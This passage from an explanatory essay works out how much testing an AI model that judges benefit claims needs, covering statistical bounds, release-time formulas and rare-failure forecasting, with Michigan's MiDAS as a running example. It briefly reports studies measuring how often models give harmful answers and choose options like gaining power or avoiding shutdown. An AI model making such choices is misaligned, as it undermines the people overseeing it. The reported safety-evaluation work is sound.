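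A clean run also proves less if the reviewers miss some of the model's errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the agency's reviewers recognise only half of all false accusations, a clean run of 10,000 tests is consistent with as many as 6,000 false accusations instead of 3,000. If the reviewers have the same misunderstanding as the model, as some Michigan staff did with MiDAS, a clean run proves nothing about that fault.

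The agency also has to decide what counts as a failure. The study with 90 prompts used three definitions. The first counted only harmful answers, the second added answers that should have been refusals, and the third added gibberish. The more queries a model answers, the more the choice of definition changes the expected number of failures.

A clean run also applies only to the version that passed. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much harm that fault could do. Littlewood therefore recommends treating a repaired safety-critical program as a new one and counting only the tests it has passed since the last repair. If the agency retrains its model after a false accusation on test 6,000, it should restart the count from zero. It should also test with new claims, because a model trained on its own mistakes may have learned the answers to the old ones.

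If a supplier updates its model every few months, it could be impossible to complete a long test before the next update. One solution is to carry over some of the evidence from the previous version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes conservative Bayesian methods that do this for self-driving cars, but the assessor has to justify assuming that the update improved the model.

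### When more clean tests lower confidence

Most of these problems make the results of different tests depend on each other. Salako and Zhao extended conservative Bayesian inference to include an assessor's doubts about independence. Their model includes the probability of failure on any one test and the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. If the second probability is higher than the first, failures come in clusters, with long runs of passes between them. In the extreme case, every result is the same as the one before. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99 percent chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or ten million.

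They considered assessors who were 5 percent sure that results clustered in this way and 5 percent sure of the opposite pattern, in which failures and passes tend to alternate. As tests without failure accumulated, the assessors' worst-case confidence that the system failed less than once in 10,000 demands rose and then fell towards zero. The possibility of clustering caused the fall, while the possibility of alternation made no noticeable difference.

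A simpler example shows why this happens. Suppose the agency is 90 percent sure that its model makes one false accusation per 100,000 claims and that its reviewers would notice it. The agency sees a 9 percent chance that the model makes one per 1,000 claims and reviewers would notice, and a 1 percent chance that it makes one per 1,000 and reviewers would never notice.

| Clean tests | Belief that the model is the better one |
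|---|---|
| 0 | 90 percent |
| 10,000 | 98.8 percent |
| 100,000 | 97 percent |
| 500,000 | 38 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 percent |

After the first 10,000 tests without a reported failure, it is very unlikely that competent reviewers are checking a bad model. But even the better model should make about ten false accusations in 1,000,000 claims. If the reviewers still report none after that many claims, the most likely explanation is that they cannot detect false accusations.

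The agency could object that the model might have a failure rate below one in 100,000, which would also explain the clean run. Conservative inference does not assume this without evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers a nuclear protection system simple enough that it may have no faults. Confidence in that system keeps rising with clean tests, but levels off short of certainty. Salako and Zhao do not extend this to self-driving cars, because they think software that relies on machine learning cannot be expected to be free of faults. The same is probably true of a model that judges whether claimants are honest.

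Even slight doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly weaken what the tests prove. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the results are independent, they can be 99 percent confident that the system fails less than about five times in 100,000 demands. If the assessor thinks there is a 0.35 percent chance that the results are clustered, the limit at the same confidence rises to one failure in ten. This is the worst case that the assessor's stated beliefs allow, so the system may be far better, but passing more tests of the same kind would not show it.

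A few failures can help. If the reviewers report one false accusation among many thousands of clean results, they can recognise at least one kind of failure, and the results cannot all be copies of each other. Salako and Zhao find that confidence can then eventually approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of clean tests needed.

The agency could test the reviewers without waiting for its model to fail, by mixing 300 accusations it knows to be false into the ones they are reviewing. If they caught all 300, the rule of three would put their chance of missing one below 1 percent, at least for the kinds of false accusation the agency had thought to include.

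## How the worthwhile amount of testing grows with scale

Testing a model costs the same whether it will decide 1,000 claims or 100,000,000. Suppose the benefits agency tests a model on 500 old claims and pays experienced staff $50 a claim to work out the right answers. The test costs $25,000, or 2.5 cents for each of the 1,000,000 decisions the model makes in a year. The agency could test its 1,000 caseworkers on the same claims, but each of them would have to decide all 500, which would take the whole staff half a year.

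The agency could test only some of its caseworkers. That would show how often the staff err on average and which mistakes they share, but not which untested caseworkers have misread a rule. In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 caseworkers had a basic misunderstanding. A sample of 50 would have about a 60 percent chance of missing all ten.

When testers find a fault in the model, one repair protects every later decision. The value of a test therefore grows with the number of decisions, N, while its cost stays the same, so an agency with more decisions to make should test more. How much more varies greatly depending on whether the agency wants to find faults, choose between the model and the caseworkers, or guarantee a limit on total failures.

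### Finding and repairing faults

A test team's returns shrink as it works, because the faults it has already repaired are no longer there to find. Suppose the model starts with a faults, the team finds the remaining ones at a rate b per week, and a week of testing costs c. After T weeks, ae^(−bT) faults are left. If each does an average of h dollars of harm per decision, then over N decisions:

Total cost = cT + hNae^(−bT)

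Another week of testing pays for itself as long as it prevents more harm than it costs. The agency should stop when the two are equal:

abhNe^(−bT) = c

T = (1/b) ln(abhN/c)

For example, a model might have 20 faults, each of which causes one wrongful refusal in 20,000 claims. Each refusal costs $2,000, so h is $0.10. The team costs $50,000 a week and, if b is 0.5, finds about 39 percent of the remaining faults each week.

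| Decisions | Best testing time | Cost of testing | Faults left | Expected harm from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.4 weeks | $69,000 | 10 | $100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.0 weeks | $300,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 10.6 weeks | $530,000 | 0.1 | $100,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 15.2 weeks | $760,000 | 0.01 | $100,000 |

Every tenfold increase in decisions adds 4.6 weeks to the best testing time, which therefore grows with the logarithm of N. The expected harm is the same in every row because the agency keeps testing until the remaining faults are rare enough to offset the extra decisions. Below 50,000 decisions, the formula gives a testing time of zero because even the first week would cost more than it saved.

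Software engineers have used this reasoning for decades. Okumoto and Goel published a formula of the same form in 1980, as Nagaraju and Fiondella recount in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*. In place of hN, it has the extra cost of removing a fault after release instead of before. *A cost-benefit stopping criterion for statistical testing* (2004) explicitly accounts for scale. It predicts the number of field failures from the system's expected reliability, the number of units in use and how much people will use them, then weighs the cost of those failures against the cost of further testing.

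The formula needs the number of faults, which nobody knows beforehand. Dalal and Mallows found a way round this in 1988. Their rule uses k, the number of faults found so far, and v, the saving from finding one before release instead of after. In the agency's notation, the team should stop as soon as:

k ≤ (c/v) × (e^(bT) − 1)/b

*When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, a later note on the paper of the same name, applies the rule to a simulated program with 1,250 faults. Finding a fault before release saves a fifth of the cost of a day's testing. The rule stops the test after 82 days, with 989 faults found and an estimated 261 left, which matches the true number. Releasing the program with that many faults is reasonable because each one is cheap to fix later. If finding each fault before release saved five times as much, the rule would continue the test until about day 166 and leave about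 52 faults. Another fivefold increase would add 84 days.

A team that follows either rule mechanically can stop testing too early. Nagaraju and Fiondella applied the Okumoto–Goel formula to a published record of 397 faults. They assumed that removing a fault cost $100 during testing and $15,000 after release, and that each unit of testing time cost $20. They recalculated the release date as the data came in, as a real team would have to. By the formula, release was first due at 30,500 time units, but the best time was 79,397. Releasing at 30,500 would have cost 21 percent more than releasing at the best time. Waiting for about 40 further checks, all of which also indicated release, would have cut the excess to 0.3 percent. The exact figures depend on the assumption that the record contained every fault in the program, which Nagaraju and Fiondella concede is unlikely.

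### Faults that are harder to find

The logarithm comes from assuming that all faults are equally easy to find, but the IBM fault data that Littlewood reproduced show that they aren't. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) attributes the variation to the way programs branch. A program reaches each piece of code through a series of branches. The chance of reaching a piece is the product of the chances at every branch, so some pieces run thousands of times more often than others. A fault in a rarely used piece seldom causes a failure, in testing or afterwards.

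They tested this on a program of more than 10,000 lines that the European Space Agency used to design antennas. How often each piece of code ran followed the expected pattern closely, and 28 known faults seemed to be scattered roughly at random among the pieces. Earlier data for several large operating systems suggest that about two thirds of faults have failure rates within a factor of 13 to 33 of the typical rate.

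Bishop and Bloomfield also give an upper limit on the expected failure rate after testing, which holds however the rates vary between faults. A fault that causes failures at rate λ has a chance of e^(−λt) of surviving a test of length t, so it adds λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate afterwards. Very frequent faults add little because the test almost certainly finds them, and very rare ones add little because they seldom cause a failure. The largest contribution, 1/(et), comes from a fault that causes one failure on average in time t. If the number of faults is a, the expected failure rate after testing is therefore at most a/(et), provided that the team repairs every fault it sees without adding new ones and that the mix of inputs stays the same.

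This limit falls much more slowly than the exponential in the agency's formula. If a test claim costs $50 and a failure costs $2,000, the agency would choose t to minimise:

50t + 2,000N × 20/(et)

The worthwhile number of test claims is about 17 times the square root of N, or 17,200 for 1,000,000 decisions and 172,000 for 100,000,000. A hundredfold increase in decisions now justifies ten times as much testing, instead of about two and a half times as much. Knowing how widely the failure rates vary can make the limit two or three times less pessimistic, but the limit still falls in proportion to 1/t.

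Recent data on AI agents also suggest that new kinds of failure keep turning up for a long time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded sessions of people working with AI coding agents. An AI judge looked for failures, which the researchers grouped into 538 types. At the start, a randomly chosen session had about a 15 percent chance of containing a type of failure the tester had not yet seen. After 3,000 sessions, that chance was below 10 percent but still far from negligible. An agency whose model fails in this many ways should not assume that the worthwhile amount of testing grows only logarithmically with scale.

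### Choosing between the model and the caseworkers

An agency that buys its model from a supplier may be unable to repair it. The agency then only has to decide whether to use the model or keep the caseworkers. Marketers face a similar choice when they test two versions of a web page on some visitors and then show everyone else the version that did better.

For that problem, Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, derive the most profitable number of people to include in each test group:

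n = √[(N/4)(s/σ)² + (¾(s/σ)²)²] − ¾(s/σ)²

Here s is the standard deviation of individual results, and σ measures how much the average results of different options vary. When N is large, n is close to (s/2σ)√N. Noisier results require a larger test, but a smaller one is enough if the options tend to differ widely, because the better option is then easy to recognise.

The square root arises because more testing reduces both the chance of choosing the worse option and the loss from doing so. After n tests of each option, the estimated difference between them is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The agency is likely to choose wrongly only if the true difference is smaller than that, and the chance of this is also roughly proportional to 1/√n. A wrong choice then loses at most about 1/√n per decision. Multiplying the chance by the loss makes the expected loss over N decisions proportional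 to N/n, while the cost of the test is proportional to n. Their sum is smallest when n is proportional to √N.

Suppose about 10 percent of the agency's decisions contain some kind of error, so s is 0.3, and the agency thinks that either option's true error rate could differ from this by about two percentage points. For 10,000 decisions, it should test each option on 600 claims. For 1,000,000 decisions the number is about 7,300, and for 100,000,000 it is about 74,800. (Feit and Berman warn that their formula gives too small a test when the rate is below 5 percent, so it would not suit wrongful refusals at 1 percent.)

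Researchers more often choose a test size that would make a given difference statistically significant, a calculation that usually doesn't depend on N. In Feit and Berman's website example, with 100,000 visitors, the profit-maximising test shows each page to 2,284 people, while a conventional significance test would need 18,468 for each page. The larger test picks the worse page 3.6 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, but it shows the worse page to thousands more people during the test, and the site ends up with 476 fewer clicks. The contrast is greater when outcomes are expensive or noisy. In an advertising example with 1,000,000 customers, from a teaching page also called *Test & Roll*, the best test puts 11,391 people in each group, while a significance test would need 4.78 million in each, nearly five times the number of customers.

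A wrong choice loses little money when the two options are nearly equal, which is when it is most likely. This is why so many mistakes are acceptable in a test designed to maximise profit. Testing somewhat more than the best amount also adds fairly little cost. By the approximation above, a test half the best size raises the combined cost of testing and wrong choices by 25 percent, while one 50 percent larger than the best size raises it by only 8 percent.

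*Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) proves that the best trial size grows with √N for many kinds of outcome and many ways of valuing them, so the square root does not depend on the details of marketing. The loss from including a patient in the trial can differ from the value of treating one later, so the result also covers an agency that tests on old claims, where testing uses staff time but gives no claimant a worse decision.

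One example is a vaccine against Hib, a bacterial infection, for Navajo children. About 5,400 were born each year, so a 20-year programme would cover 108,000. The best trial would give 3,162 children the vaccine and 1,585 a placebo. A simpler approximation gives group sizes of 3,524 and 2,089, but using them raises the expected number of infections over the 20 years only from 416.9 to 417.4. An agency that gets its test size slightly wrong should lose very little.

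Stallard and colleagues also consider the case where nobody knows how long a treatment will stay in use. If there is a small, constant chance after each patient that something better will replace it, the expected number of patients takes the place of N. The same should hold for a benefits model that a newer version could replace at any time. An agency that expects to switch models after 1,000,000 decisions should test each model as if N were 1,000,000, even if it plans to keep using models of some kind for decades.

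Agencies usually know far more about their caseworkers than about a new model. If the caseworkers' error rate is well established, Stallard and colleagues' formula assigns every test to the model. Good records of past human decisions can therefore nearly halve the number of new tests.

An agency that has to justify its choice to others may still need a larger test than the formula gives, because the formula accounts only for how well a treatment works, not for whether the trial convinces anyone. In one of Stallard and colleagues' drug examples, if the drug had no net benefit, a trial of about the best size would still recommend it 39 percent of the time. That does no harm on average if the drug is no worse than the alternative, but a regulator or a court may want stronger evidence.

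### Guaranteeing a limit on total failures

Some agencies may want to promise that the model will cause no more than a certain number of failures over all N of its decisions. By the last section's rule of three, an agency needs N/10 tests with no failures to show with 95 percent confidence that the expected number is at most 30. The number of tests needed therefore grows in proportion to N.

| Aim | 1,000,000 decisions | 100,000,000 decisions | Grows with |
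|---|---|---|---|
| Find and repair equally common faults | 6.0 weeks | 15.2 weeks | log N |
| Choose between the model and the caseworkers | 7,300 claims for each | 74,800 claims for each | √N |
| Limit expected failures to 30 | 100,000 clean tests | 10,000,000 clean tests | N |

If staff had to check every answer at $50 each, the 10,000,000 tests would cost $500 million. Thirty wrongful refusals do about $60,000 of harm, so no agency should spend $500 million to rule out slightly more than thirty. The guarantee makes sense only for far worse failures, such as deaths.

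A rule that sets a maximum error rate, by contrast, does not require more testing as a model makes more decisions. Showing that a model fails on fewer than one claim in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, whether it will make 1 million decisions or 100 million, but the same rate allows 100 times as many failures over the larger number.

### The cost of waiting

So far we have counted only the money spent on testing. But testing also delays the model's release, and if the model is better than the caseworkers, people suffer from avoidable mistakes in the meantime. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (Dalal and Mallows, 1990) counts the lost economic opportunity as part of the cost of testing. Koch and Kubat had already included a penalty for late release in 1983.

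Suppose the model would be in use for a year and would do 52 cents less harm per decision than the caseworkers. Each week of delay leaves one fifty-second of the decisions to the caseworkers, so it costs one cent for every decision in N. If d is that cost per decision, a week of delay costs dN on top of the team's $50,000, and the best testing time becomes:

T = (1/b) ln[abhN/(c + dN)]

| Decisions | Best delay if waiting is free | Best delay if d is $0.01 |
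|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 6.0 weeks | 5.6 weeks |
| 10,000,000 | 10.6 weeks | 8.4 weeks |
| 100,000,000 | 15.2 weeks | 9.1 weeks |

As N grows, the team's wages become negligible next to the harm from delay. That harm and the harm from faults both grow in proportion to N, so N cancels out, and the best delay approaches (1/b) ln(abh/d), or 9.2 weeks. An agency with a billion decisions to make should wait hardly any longer than one with 100 million.

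Fifty-two cents is a small advantage, equivalent to preventing one wrongful refusal in about 3,800 claims. If the model prevented one wrongful refusal in every 200 claims, the best delay would never exceed 3.3 weeks. If the agency also counted savings on salaries, and the total advantage exceeded $52 a claim, the best choice under the formula would be to release the model without any tests. But this counts a dollar saved by the agency as equal to a dollar lost by a claimant, which many people would reject.

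The argument also assumes that the model is better than the people it replaces, which is partly what the tests are meant to find out. Each extra week that Michigan waited to switch on MiDAS would have spared people false accusations. An agency should therefore compare the model with its caseworkers before it counts delay as a harm. The comparison may not take long, because a small test is enough to detect a large difference.

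### More testers instead of more weeks

If waiting is expensive, the agency can pay more people to test at the same time. Ten teams cost $500,000 a week. If they never duplicate each other's work, they also find faults ten times as fast.

| | One team | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| Best delay for 100,000,000 decisions | 9.1 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| Cost of testing | $460,000 | $650,000 |
| Cost of waiting | $9.1 million | $1.3 million |
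| Expected harm from remaining faults | $2.1 million | $0.3 million |
| Total | $11.7 million | $2.3 million |

The ten teams finish sooner and leave about a seventh as many faults. For 1,000,000 decisions, they would lower the total only from about $458,000 to $406,000. At larger scale, an agency therefore has a strong reason to test more intensively before release, but a much weaker reason to test for longer.

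The ten teams will find some of the same faults. Pollanen (2026) shows in *The Price of Correlated Tests* that tests that tend to give the same result add less than the same number of independent tests. In his example, a developer releases only models that pass every test and wants 99 percent of the released models to be good. In one configuration, this takes 8 tests if their results are independent, 74 at a correlation of 0.3 and 5,182 at a correlation of 0.5. In the last case, the tests also reject more than nine out of ten good models. Ten teams with the same instructions and the same sample of claims could therefore achieve little more than one team, so they should work on different kinds of claims or use different methods.

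Each team also needs experts to check the model's answers, which takes far longer than running the tests. To save expert time, Li and colleagues used an automatic labeller to judge every session, then checked a random sample of its verdicts to correct statistically for its mistakes. To show that the chance of a new type of failure was below 10 percent, they had to run 8,943 sessions but check an average of only 896. Without the labeller, they would have had to run and check 3,045.

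This trade should suit an agency that can run its model cheaply. But the "correct" labels in the experiment also came from an AI judge, so the result shows how much checking the method can save, not how well such a judge would agree with experienced caseworkers.

Some work also has to happen in order. One fault can hide another, so testers may have to repair the first before they can find the second, and they have to retest the model after each repair. Nine more teams may help very little with this sequential work.

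### A charge for risk

All these formulas minimise the expected cost and ignore its spread. A risk-averse agency can add a penalty proportional to the variance. If the agency is unsure of the model's error rate, this penalty grows with the square of N, because a rate that turns out higher than expected applies to every decision.

The earlier model's error rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 percent. At $2,000 per refusal, the standard deviation of the total harm is about $10 million for 1,000,000 decisions and $1 billion for 100,000,000. Expected harm grows 100-fold, but variance grows 10,000-fold. If the agency instead hired 100 times as many caseworkers with independent faults, variance would grow only 100-fold, so the charge per decision would stay the same.

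The charge can be added to the formula for finding faults. If the number of remaining faults follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of independent rare events do, its variance equals its average. Each fault does hN dollars of harm, so each adds (hN)² to the variance of the total harm. Suppose the agency sets the charge so that a fault with an expected harm of x dollars counts as x + x²/1,000,000 dollars.

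With 1,000,000 decisions, a fault does $100,000 of harm and counts as $110,000, so the best testing time rises only slightly, from 6.0 to 6.2 weeks. With 100,000,000 decisions, a fault does $10 million of harm but counts as $110 million, and the best testing time rises from 15.2 to 20.0 weeks.

When the cost of waiting is included, the charge raises the best testing time for 100,000,000 decisions from 9.1 to 13.9 weeks. The best time also no longer levels off as the number of decisions grows, because the charge grows faster than the cost of waiting. The case for releasing a widely used model quickly therefore depends partly on the agency being indifferent to risk. That indifference could be reasonable for a government with many unrelated programmes, but not if they all use the same model.

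Someone has to choose the size of the charge, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. The one million in the example is a choice about how much an agency should pay to avoid a disaster. Some later release formulas let the user set a tolerance for risk, according to Nagaraju and Fiondella, but somebody still has to choose that tolerance.

Li and colleagues point out that no amount of random sampling can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. The harm from a single failure therefore needs an upper limit. A benefits agency can set one itself, for instance by requiring a caseworker's approval before the model seizes money. That would reduce the harm from faults that no test has found.

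### Numbers the agency rarely has

The agency knows what a week of testing costs. It has to estimate almost everything else, and some errors matter much more than others.

The fault-finding formula depends on a, h and N only through a logarithm, so even large errors in them change the best testing time modestly. If the model has 200 faults instead of 20, or each does ten times as much harm, the best testing time increases by only 4.6 weeks. The formula is more sensitive to b, the speed at which the team finds faults, and errors in b become more costly as the number of decisions grows. Suppose the agency believes b is 0.5 when it is 0.25. For 1,000,000 decisions, it stops testing after 6.0 weeks instead of 9.2, which raises the total cost by about 13 percent. For 100,000,000, it stops after 15.2 weeks instead of 27.6, and the total cost more than triples, from $1.6 million to $5.2 million.

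How quickly the team finds faults depends on how well the tests match real use. If few test claims come from seasonal workers, the team will be slow to find faults that affect them. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) calls the operational profile, which is how often each kind of use occurs, "notoriously hard to estimate". It suggests instead letting real users try the software and counting the defects that exactly one of them has met. If 1,000 such encounters include 20 defects seen only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter involves a new defect is 20/1,000, or 2 percent.

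The estimate is simple and needs no assumptions about how many defects there are. It is slightly too high on average, but it can easily be too low in any one test, so it is less of an upper bound than the title suggests. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 encounters, it was below the true value 43 percent of the time. The method of Li and colleagues gives a limit that holds with a stated confidence, even if testers look at the results after every session and stop as soon as they are satisfied. Both methods require test users who resemble the eventual users or differ from them in a known way. Volunteers who try a benefits website, for example, may have little in common with people who have just lost their jobs.

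When choosing between a model and caseworkers, the hardest number to find is σ, the typical variation between options. Feit and Berman estimated theirs from 2,101 earlier website tests. An agency buying its first model has no such history. If it assumes twice the true variation, its test will be about half the best size. It could estimate σ from other agencies' results, provided their claims and rules are similar.

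Exposure is also uncertain, although the agency partly controls it. If the agency would notice a fault within a month instead of a year, N for that fault falls by a factor of 12, and the best testing time before release falls by about five weeks. By the same calculation, a company that can repair faults cheaply after release has a commercial reason to test less beforehand. In both cases, the shorter test is justified only for the kinds of fault that someone will notice.

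## Finding rare failures without millions of random tests

By the rule of three, a model that makes no false accusations in 10,000 tests could still make 3,000 in 10,000,000 decisions. This limit is loose partly because each test is recorded only as a pass or fail. If the model has a 10 percent chance of accusing an honest claimant but happens not to, it gets the same pass as if it had no chance of accusing them. Testers can learn more from the same claims by measuring how close the model came to failing.

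### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses in a small test to predict failures in a much larger batch of queries. For each test query, they estimate the chance that the model's answer will show the bad behaviour. One way is to ask the same question hundreds of times and count the bad answers. Another uses the probability that a language model calculates for every word it might write next. If the bad answer is a particular word or sentence, a tester with access to those probabilities can find the chance of that answer in one run, even if it is one in a million.

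Much of the danger in a large batch comes from the few queries with the highest chances. A test of 1,000 queries shows roughly how bad the worst query in 1,000 is, but the agency needs to know about the worst in 10,000,000. To extend the trend, the researchers convert each chance p into a score, which rises as p rises:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

According to the statistical theory of extreme values, the share of queries that score above ψ often shrinks exponentially once ψ is high enough. The logarithm of that share then follows a straight line with a negative slope, a:

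ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst query in n, they set the share to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back into a chance:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of p(n) by the same fraction. Suppose the agency's model answers each claim with "fraud" or "no fraud", and the agency records the probability the model gives to "fraud" on each of 1,000 old claims from people known to be honest. The tenth-highest probability, which represents the worst claim in 100, is 10⁻⁶. The highest, which represents the worst in 1,000, is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast shrinks it by a third again for each further tenfold increase in claims.

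| Number of claims | Chance of a false accusation on the worst claim |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 6 |

If this trend holds, the model would falsely accuse about 13 people in 10,000,000 claims. About 90 percent of those accusations would come from claims riskier than any in the test, so this estimate depends almost entirely on the trend continuing beyond the tested range.

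Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, using automatically written queries that asked for dangerous information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were that close. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which assumed the scores followed a bell curve, was off by a factor of about 250. It also guessed too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the main method. This difference matters because low guesses can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

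Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers put each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times and looked for any useful answer. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

The method also worked when nobody was trying to misuse the model. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the assistants multiple-choice questions that included a bad option, such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by about 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the test had led the model to choose badly, which is when a forecast matters most.

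All of this assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. That would stop being true for the agency if a factory closed or if claimants learned which wording gets a claim approved. Even if nothing changes, the test may happen to miss some rare groups, and the ten highest scores would carry no information about them. The agency would also be extending its trend by a factor of 10,000, while Jones and colleagues never went beyond about 1,000. It could use the forecast to decide whether more testing is urgent, but it shouldn't treat 13 as a limit.

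### Testing more where failure is likely

Caseworkers usually have some idea of where a model will go wrong. If they suspect it will misjudge seasonal workers, who file 2 percent of claims, a random sample is wasteful because it consists mostly of other people's claims. *Importance sampling* tests the suspect cases more often than they occur in real use, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

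Estimated p = (1/t) × sum, over all failures, of (frequency in real use ÷ frequency in the test)

Suppose the model falsely accuses one seasonal worker in 200 and nobody else, so p is 1 in 10,000. The agency doesn't know this and runs 10,000 tests.

| | Random sample | Half the tests on seasonal workers |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers' claims tested | 200 | 5,000 |
| Expected false accusations | 1 | 25 |
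| Weight of each | 1 | 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04 |
| Average estimate of p | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

Both methods give the right answer on average, but the random sample often finds no false accusations. It would need 250,000 tests to be as precise as the targeted sample.

The agency learns less about everyone else this way. Only 5,000 tests cover other claimants, and even if none of them fails, the rule of three still allows for about 5,900 false accusations among the 9,800,000 claims those people will file. If all 10,000 tests had been drawn at random and none had failed, the limit for all claimants would have been 3,000. A single failure outside the suspect group would also have a weight of 1.96 and triple the estimate. If the agency had used 99 percent of its tests on seasonal workers, that weight would be 98, and one such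 failure would account for almost all of the estimate.

For this reason, testers usually run a substantial share of their tests under normal conditions. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, calls this a defensive mixture. It also describes how to find the risky region when nobody knows where it is. Testers use a statistical model of the results so far to estimate where safe behaviour turns unsafe, and run the next tests near that boundary. They then sample heavily from the risky side, reweight the results and calculate an upper limit on the failure probability. DNV reports that this gave tighter limits than random testing for a simulated car following another and a simulated drone holding its height.

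Both simulations describe the situation with a few numbers, such as distance and speed, so "near the boundary" has a clear meaning. Nearness is harder to define for benefit claims. Staff could group claims by features they understand, such as the type of employer, but a fault may depend on a feature they would never think to list.

### Making a model's rare answers common

Importance sampling can also target a model's answers instead of the questions. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show why this is useful in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to five small, openly available language models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 attempts, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figures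 were 1 percent and 27 percent.

Running every request 10,000 times is expensive, so the researchers made an unsafe version of each model. They added a fixed adjustment to its internal activity that made refusals less likely. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it:

Estimated chance = (1/k) × sum, over the harmful answers among k samples, of (probability under the original ÷ probability under the unsafe version)

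If the unsafe version gives an answer once in 100 attempts and the original would give it once in 100,000, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a harmful-answer rate of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 95 percent chance of containing no harmful answers.

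If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, most of its harmful answers are ones the original would almost never write, and the estimate depends on a few samples with large weights. The researchers reduced this problem by blending the two models' probabilities and by switching to the original model after the first few words. They used an automatic search to find the best settings.

Because the researchers could measure small chances without running millions of tests, they could check how much the wording of a request matters. They had another AI model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, none of them intended as tricks. One hateful request had about a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, but the worst of its rewordings had a 19 percent chance. A model that reliably handles a question in one form may fail often when someone else asks the same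 thing in different words.

The researchers also used the measured chances from 30 percent of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70 percent, and they predicted them well. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the requests in the 70 percent closely resembled some in the 30 percent. Entirely new requests would be harder to predict.

This method requires access to the model's internals, so an agency that reaches its model through a supplier's website could not use it, though the supplier could use it on the agency's behalf. The method also requires someone or something to recognise the bad answers, and the researchers used an AI judge. A judge that can spot a harmful reply to a request may be much worse at spotting a false accusation, because that requires facts about the claimant.

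### Proving part of a program correct

For ordinary code, a tool can sometimes prove that a program behaves correctly on a whole class of inputs, which sampling can't do. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines such proofs with sampling. Its tool divides the possible inputs into regions according to which branches of the program they follow. It tries to prove that every input in a region gives the right result, and samples only from the regions where it has no such proof.

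One example is a safety monitor that always returns "safe" for readings below 50, which make up 99.43 percent of real inputs. A single proof covers all of those, so only the remaining 0.57 percent need testing. In general, if a share w of real inputs is unproven, showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate p is below a target τ takes 3w/τ tests without a failure, instead of 3/τ. For a target of one in a billion, that means 3 billion tests without any proof, 3 million if all but 0.1 percent of inputs are proven safe, and 3,000 if all but one in a million are.

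The method works only if the program always gives the same output for the same input and the tester knows how often each input occurs. Ray and Thakkar's tool also handles only whole-number inputs and fairly simple arithmetic. They could evaluate 126 of the 601 programs in a public collection. The others used unsupported features, ran too long, crashed during the analysis or took no input. Plain sampling gave a narrower range than the combined method on 62 of the 126.

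A language model is much harder to analyze this way. It puts every claim through the same long series of multiplications with billions of learned numbers, so it has no useful branches along which to divide the inputs. Nobody can write down how often each possible letter from an employer will occur. Whether an accusation is false also depends on what the claimant intended, which no proof tool can check.

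MiDAS, however, was ordinary code. The rule that treated an unanswered questionnaire as intentional fraud was a branch in a program, and a tool like this could in principle have shown that every claimant who reached that branch would be found guilty. (So could anyone who read the rule.)

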